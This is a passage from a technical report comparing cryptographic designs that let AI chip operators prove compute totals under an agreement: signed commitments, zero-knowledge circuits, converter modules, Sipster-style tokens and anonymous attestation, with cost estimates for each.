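If she used the middle line, the price would be only 6 + (9 − 3) × 5 = 36, but she could not prove that 9 lies between 3 and 7. The supplier multiplies the price commitments from all the readings and checks that the product opens to the bill.

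A fleet operator could use a signed table of chip models and conversion ratios in the same way, as long as the public list of chips does not reveal their models.

The bands can also apply to a day's or a month's total. The parties then multiply the commitments first and need only one proof for the total. This matters for a large fleet because the general protocol is thousands of times slower per reading than multiplying commitments.

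Rial and Danezis also allow prices that follow a polynomial, such as a₀ + a₁v + a₂v². The supplier signs every coefficient, so the proof grows with the number of coefficients. In the 2016 version, where the meters sign plain readings, Rial and colleagues replace the coefficients with a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes the whole polynomial. The customer can then prove the polynomial's value at her hidden reading with a proof that stays the same size however many coefficients there are.

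The 2016 version also supports tariffs that depend on past use. The customer commits to her total for the previous period, proves that it matches that period's readings, and uses a tariff line valid for that total. An agreement on AI could reduce an operator's allowance this way after a month of heavy use. Rial and colleagues report no new timings.

### Signed commitments as inputs to a general proof

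Designing a separate proof for each rule takes expert work. An operator could instead write the rule as a circuit and use the signed commitments as inputs. The verifier checks the chips' signatures outside the proof, and the operator proves that it knows openings of the commitments and that the committed numbers satisfy the rule.

With an ordinary proof system, this saves less than expected, because the circuit has to compute vG + rH to check an opening. That takes two scalar multiplications, as many as an ECDSA signature check. The estimates below use El Housni and colleagues' counts for one scalar multiplication and Condrey's figure for the hash.

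| How the reading enters the proof | Constraints per reading |
|---|---|
| Checking an ECDSA signature on P-256 | about 158,000, plus 25,000 for a SHA-256 hash |
| Opening a commitment on P-256 | at most 158,000 |
| Opening a commitment on Jubjub, a circuit-friendly curve | about 4,800 |
| A proof system that accepts Pedersen commitments | none for the opening |

The circuit avoids the hash and the search for the chip's key in the list, but it still has to do the curve arithmetic. The circuit-friendly curve removes most of that arithmetic, but it would do the same for signatures, so it is not a reason to prefer commitments.

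The last row describes a commit-and-prove system. *Artemis* (2024), a paper on proofs about machine-learning models, defines this as a proof system whose public inputs include commitments to some of the prover's hidden values. The system itself guarantees that the circuit uses the committed values, so the circuit contains only the rule.

For chips, the commitment's public values, g and h, must not depend on the rule, because the manufacturer fixes them long before anyone knows every rule. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) notes that an early system, Geppetto, does not meet this requirement but a later one, Adaptive Pinocchio, does. The 2019 framework LegoSNARK combines several commit-and-prove systems and includes a version of Groth16 that accepts Pedersen-like commitments.

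The curves are an obstacle here too. Groth16 needs a curve with an operation called a pairing, which neither P-256 nor P-384 supports efficiently. An operator with P-384 commitments could commit to each reading again on a suitable curve and prove, outside the circuit, that both commitments contain the same number. Checking those proofs would probably take the verifier about as long as three signature checks per reading, or half an hour for 3 million daily readings. Bulletproofs work on ordinary curves and can handle general circuits as well as ranges, but the verifier's work grows with the size of the circuit.

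The operator can often avoid most of this work by adding the chips' commitments together first. A rule about 24 weekly totals then needs only 24 openings in the proof, however many chips contributed, so even the compute-heavy method is practical.

Anonymous credentials are a precedent for dividing the work this way. In *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), a user first presents each credential, revealing only salted hashes of the necessary attributes, which act as commitments. In a second step, the user proves a rule about those attributes. A single large circuit would give the verifier only one proof to check, but the two-step method is more modular, according to the paper. With chips, a new rule would likewise change only the second step.

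### Changing the rule after the chips have shipped

Rial and Danezis designed their protocol so that suppliers could introduce unforeseen calculations without changing or re-certifying the meters. Both accelerator designs share this advantage, as long as the chips already record the data the new rule uses.

| Change | Signed-commitment design | Signed-reading design |
|---|---|---|
| New limit or public weights | software | software |
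| New caps, windows or bands | software, with more proofs | software, with a new circuit |
| Shorter epochs | firmware | firmware |
| A new quantity to count | firmware or silicon | firmware or silicon |
| A new commitment scheme | firmware or silicon | software |

Even a software change takes some care. If the supplier signs a new tariff with its old key, a customer could keep using a cheaper line from the old tariff, so Rial and Danezis suggest a new key for each tariff. In the signed-reading design, experts must review each new circuit, and Groth16 would also need a new setup ceremony.

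The length of the epoch is harder to change. Nobody can divide a daily reading into trustworthy hourly ones, although anyone can combine 24 hourly commitments into a daily one. A manufacturer could have the chips sign more often than current rules require, but this would create more records and, in the signed-commitment design, reveal more detail about outages.

A better measure of computing power might also need new counters. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares how well chips run inference, based on memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. If the index gives each chip model a fixed score, the parties only have to update the weights. But a rule based on how much data each chip actually moved would need a counter for that data, which the chip may not have.

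The commitment scheme is the only item in the table for which the designs differ in what must change on the chip. The parties might want to replace it because of the threat from quantum computers, because someone has learned how g and h are related, or because the best proof systems accept commitments only on another curve. Changing g and h takes only a firmware update, unless the manufacturer has built them into the silicon. A programmable core like OpenTitan's could also switch curves through a firmware update. Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine supports only P-384, so arithmetic on a new curve would have to run more slowly in software on the chip's security processor, or wait for the next generation of silicon.

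## Can the work be split between chip and proof?

A manufacturer can also choose a design between these two. A chip that can't compute Pedersen commitments can still do other work that shortens the proof, and another device or the operator's own software can turn signed readings into commitments later.

### Adding before signing

The simplest way to reduce the work is to have each chip sign fewer numbers, for example one cumulative total a month. The claim is about the increase during the month, so the circuit also needs each chip's closing total from the previous month. It can take these totals from a digest in the previous month's proof, as it does with sequence numbers.

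A trusted component in each server could also add up its chips' readings and sign only the sum. With eight accelerators to a server, the example fleet would have 12,500 signatures a month instead of 100,000. With one component for each 72-GPU rack, it would have 1,389. At Marlin's speed, proving on one eight-core machine would take 13 hours with per-server sums or 88 minutes with per-rack sums, instead of 4.4 days.

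Collecting sums from a fleet of this size looks feasible. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tells chip designers how customers use their GPUs. Software on each machine gathers samples from the performance counters into histograms, encrypts them and sends them to a server, which adds them up without decrypting them. In a simulation with 100,000 GPUs, one rented server costing about $6,000 a year could handle the load, and applications slowed by 0.045% on average. However, Penrose assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and no chip signs its counts, so an operator could submit invented ones.

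Server totals also prevent the verifier from enforcing a cap on each chip or spot-checking a single reading. An operator could move an accelerator to an unlisted server and leave the old server's total looking plausible. To prevent this, the component has to list the chips whose counts it added up. It also has to authenticate those chips, because their counts travel over wiring that the operator can reach.

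### Signing a hash

A chip can commit to its reading with an ordinary hash function. It hashes the reading together with a random value, then signs the hash along with the usual labels. The operator receives the reading and the random value. The verifier checks the signature outside the proof, as in the signed-commitment design. But the verifier can't add the hashes to get a commitment to the total, so the operator must prove that it knows the reading and random value behind each of the 100,000 hashes and that the readings sum to at most L.

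Mobile driving licences already use signed hashes. In the standard format that Frigo and shelat describe, the state signs a salted hash of each attribute, and the holder reveals only the attributes she wants to show. Two businesses that compare records can recognise the same licence, so a holder would need a fresh one for each business to prevent this. Metering records identify the chip anyway, so this weakness matters less for them.

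Any chip that signs messages already hashes them, so this adds only a random value and a second hash. There is no second generator that someone could have chosen dishonestly. The binding property depends on the hash function rather than on discrete logarithms, so a quantum computer would not break it.

The table compares the circuits for one reading. The ECDSA count comes from gnark and the Poseidon count from Condrey.

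| What the circuit checks | Constraints per reading | 100,000 readings at Marlin's speed |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signature on P-256 | about 294,000 | 4.4 days |
| SHA-256 hash, one block (Frigo and shelat) | 29,725 | 11 hours |
| Poseidon hash | about 250 | 5 minutes |

The signed-reading design has to verify both the message hash and the signature inside the proof, so having the chip sign a SHA-256 commitment instead makes the circuit about eleven times smaller. The saving is smaller in a prover built for ECDSA. In Frigo and shelat's 2024 measurements, each additional signature in a proof took 23 to 28 milliseconds and each additional hash block about 9, so the proof would become roughly four times faster. The choice of proof system matters even more, since proving a single hash block took 10.7 milliseconds with their combined system and 273 with Ligero alone.

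Poseidon is not a standardised hash function and would require a new routine on the chip. At the Flock prover's claimed speed, an operator could prove the openings of 100,000 hashes in a few seconds, so there is little reason to ask for Poseidon.

Signed photographs raise the same question of how much work the signer should do. VerITAS, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, proves edits to signed photographs and has separate modes for weak and powerful signers. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) adopt its trust model in *HyperVerITAS*, where the verifier trusts the device that produced the image but not the editing software. They report that VerITAS needs up to 120 GB of memory. A weak signer is much less of a problem for metering, because a reading and its random value fit into one 64-byte hash block, whereas the signature on a photograph covers millions of numbers.

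### A module that converts readings

If the chips only sign plain readings, a separate module in each server could make the commitments.

1. The chips send their signed readings to the module.
2. The module checks each signature against the keys of the chips in its server.
3. It adds the readings, commits to the sum, signs the commitment and its labels, and gives the opening to the operator.
4. The verifier checks the module's signature and multiplies the commitments from all the modules.

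The operator then only has to prove that the total is within the limit. Based on Caliptra's timings, a module for eight chips would need about 32 milliseconds per epoch to check eight signatures, compute one commitment and produce one signature.

A guarantee processor could do this. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding one to existing servers through a spare expansion slot, or building it into a replacement for the network card or the server's management controller. Either option would need less help from the accelerator's manufacturer than a change to the chip. They also want it to work with different makes of accelerator and to be available at short notice, in case states agree on a treaty without years of preparation. They roughly guess that an acceptable cost increase would be 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations require the hardware.

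Petrie and Aarne warn that a retrofitted device is easier to separate from its accelerator, and that a sophisticated operator might fake the data it reads through the expansion slot. Signed readings remove much of this danger, since the module would reject an altered reading and detect a missing sequence number. But current accelerators don't sign readings, so they would need new firmware or silicon before a module could rely on their readings.

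The verifier now has to trust the module as well as the chips. It never sees the chips' signatures, so it relies on the module to check them and add up the readings correctly. Anyone who extracted the module's key could sign a commitment to any number, even if every chip's reading was accurate.

This may still be a good trade, because a small module is easier to inspect than an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source, and think an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for verifying past use. The operator could also keep the chips' signed readings so that the verifier can compare a random sample of them with the modules' commitments.

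### Converting outside the hardware

The operator could also do the conversion itself, as the user does in Rial and Danezis's modified construction. It could then add up the commitments for any later claim without proving the signatures again.

The special-purpose proof ZKAttest is not suited to this because it hides the signer's key but leaves the signed message public. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021) designed it to let people show a website that they own a genuine security key without revealing which one. Their method uses the same rearranged ECDSA check as Tehrani's circuit, Q = zR − (e/r)G, where z = s/r. The prover publishes R, which reveals nothing about the key, and commits to z and to the coordinates of Q.

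In the earlier example with G = (5, 1), the signature was (7, 9), e was 3 and R was 10G. Modulo 19, z = 9/7 = 4 and e/r = 3/7 = 14. This gives 4 × 10G − 14G = 26G, which equals 7G, the public key.

The coordinates wrap around at a different prime from the multipliers, so a prover normally has to split numbers into limbs. Faz-Hernández and colleagues avoid this by committing to the coordinates on a second curve whose number of points equals the coordinates' prime. They found such a curve for P-384, and the search for a matching curve took at most about two minutes on a laptop.

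The prover must then show that it multiplied R by the hidden z. It picks a random number a, commits to the point aR, and answers one of two questions:

- The verifier may ask for a, and check the commitment to aR.
- The verifier may instead ask for a − z, and for a proof that the committed points aR and zR differ by (a − z)R.

Neither answer alone reveals z. A cheating prover can prepare for only one of the two questions, so it fails each round with probability one half, and its chance of passing all 128 rounds is negligible.

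The implementation runs in a web browser and takes up to ten seconds to make a proof. Verification takes half a second because the website checks only 20 randomly chosen rounds. A forger therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on each attempt, which is acceptable for a website that can limit attempts. At ten seconds each, proving 100,000 records would take about 12 days, and verifying them would take about 14 hours. Compiled code should be considerably faster.

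To convert a hidden reading, the operator would also have to hide e and prove that it is the hash of that reading. Proofs like ZKAttest work well for sums and products of committed numbers, but SHA-256 consists largely of operations on bits. A general proof system can handle both, though its circuit would also have to recompute the Pedersen commitment, which takes about as many constraints as checking the signature. Conversion would therefore roughly double the proving work of the signed-reading design, so it makes sense mainly for an operator that expects to prove many different claims about the same readings.

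ZKAttest fits better with chips that sign Pedersen commitments, because the signed commitment can stay public while the proof hides which chip signed it. The chip would have to leave its identity out of the message, and the verifier would need another way to detect repeats. If the operator proved the same signature to two verifiers, the verifiers could link the proofs because both contain R.

Faz-Hernández and colleagues also corrected an error in an earlier published proof. Its verification step ignored one of the commitments, so an attacker could have replaced that commitment with any value. Special-purpose proofs therefore need expert review, just as circuits do.

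### Receipts that need the verifier's help

In *Sipster*, Chow, Li and colleagues describe a way to pay electricity bills without zero-knowledge proofs. A household can prove that it has paid for everything it used without revealing how much that was. The meter signs a random token for each unit of the bill instead of plain readings.

1. For each unit, the meter picks a random group element R and a random exponent r. It signs g^r R and gives this token to the household. It also keeps a running product of the R values and a running sum of the exponents.
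2. The household pays for one unit anonymously and presents the token. The utility checks the meter's signature and raises the token to a secret power α. The result is the receipt.
3. At the end of the month, the meter signs the product of its R values together with the household's identity, and gives the household the sum of the exponents.
4. The household multiplies its receipts and uses that sum to remove the factors of g. This leaves the signed product raised to the power α, which the utility can check.

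Working modulo 23, let g = 2 and α = 3. For the first unit, R = 4 and r = 2, so the token is 4 × 4 = 16. For the second, R = 3 and r = 5, so the token is 9 × 3 = 4. The receipts are 16³ = 2 and 4³ = 18, and their product is 13. The exponents r sum to 7, so the household divides by (2³)^7 = 12 and gets 3. The meter's signed product is 4 × 3 = 12, and 12³ is also 3.

The combined receipt is a single group element, however many units it covers. In the prototype, verifying a bill for 100 units took 9 milliseconds. The meter, a board with a 1.5 GHz ARM processor, took about 34 milliseconds to issue each token.

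In this scheme, the utility must process every token because only the utility knows α. If a household could make its own receipts, they would not show that it had paid.

A verifier could use the same idea to ration computation. If one token stood for 10^20 operations, the monthly limit of 10^26 would be a million tokens, and the verifier would refuse to process more. At the prototype's speed, processing a million tokens would take about 26 minutes of computing time. But the verifier would learn the fleet's total by counting the tokens. Sipster hides each household among many others that pay over an anonymous network. That wouldn't work for an operator dealing with its own verifier, because the verifier would know that every token came from that operator.

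The meter's signature on a token could also identify the household. Chow and colleagues therefore assume that meters in an area are indistinguishable and suggest group signatures as one way to achieve this.

### Chips that sign anonymously

Anonymous attestation lets a chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. One scheme is BBS+, which Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann presented in a 2016 paper on anonymous attestation. The chip holds a secret number x, and the manufacturer signs x to create a credential. To sign a Pedersen commitment, the chip proves it knows an x with a valid credential and ties this proof to the commitment.

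The verifier still has to detect a chip that reports twice in one epoch. To allow this, the chip can add a tag B^x to each record, where x is its secret exponent and B is a group element that anyone can derive from the epoch's label. Modulo 23, a chip with x = 4 produces the tag 12 in an epoch with B = 3, and 16 in an epoch with B = 2. If the chip submitted a second record for the first epoch, that record would also carry 12. With full-sized numbers, nobody without x can link the chip's tags from different epochs.

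If the manufacturer uses a separate credential key for this operator's 100,000 chips, the verifier can confirm that none is missing by counting 100,000 different tags. The verifier can see how many chips were off in a given hour but cannot follow one chip from hour to hour.

Frigo and shelat measured 10.2 milliseconds to make a BBS+ proof and 8 to check it on a server processor. At that rate, 100,000 records would take about 17 minutes to prove and 13 to check, plus a little time for the tags. The main obstacle is that BBS+ needs a pairing-friendly curve, so accelerator manufacturers would have to add new cryptography to their hardware.

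Anonymity also helps a thief. Frigo and shelat note that a copied anonymous credential is hard to revoke because using it reveals nothing that identifies the copy. In a fleet, the verifier would not know which chip to inspect after a theft, so anonymity would make range proofs for every record even more important.

A simpler way to hide a chip's identity is to give many chips the same key. Under the FIDO standard for login devices, at least 100,000 devices share a certificate. In metering, however, the verifier could not tell whether two records came from the same chip or different ones, and extracting the key from one chip would compromise every chip that shared it.

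### The designs side by side

The table assumes 100,000 monthly readings and, for server totals and modules, eight chips per server. The times are rough estimates from different machines, and those for signed readings assume combined proofs.

| Design | Chip work per reading | Prover work | Verifier work | What the verifier sees besides the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commitments | commitment and signature | under 1 second | about 20 seconds | chips, epochs and gaps |
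| Signed readings | signature | 37 minutes to 4.4 days | under 1 second | nothing more, if the operator hides the keys |
| Signed readings, added per server | none or a signature, plus one signature per server | 5 minutes to 13 hours | under 1 second | nothing more, if the operator hides the keys |
| Signed SHA-256 hashes | extra hash and signature | seconds to 11 hours | about 20 seconds, plus the proof | chips, epochs and gaps |
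| Converter module | signature, with the commitment made in the module | under 1 second | about 3 seconds | modules, epochs and gaps |
| Conversion by the operator | signature | about twice that for signed readings | under 1 second, if combined | number of commitments |
| Signed commitments with ZKAttest | commitment and signature | about 12 days in a browser | about 14 hours | number of records |
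| Signed commitments with anonymous attestation | commitment and anonymous signature | about 17 minutes, partly on the chip | about 13 minutes | number of chips reporting |
| Tokens, as in Sipster | one signed token per unit | a few multiplications per token | about 26 minutes, spread over the month | the total, if there is only one operator |
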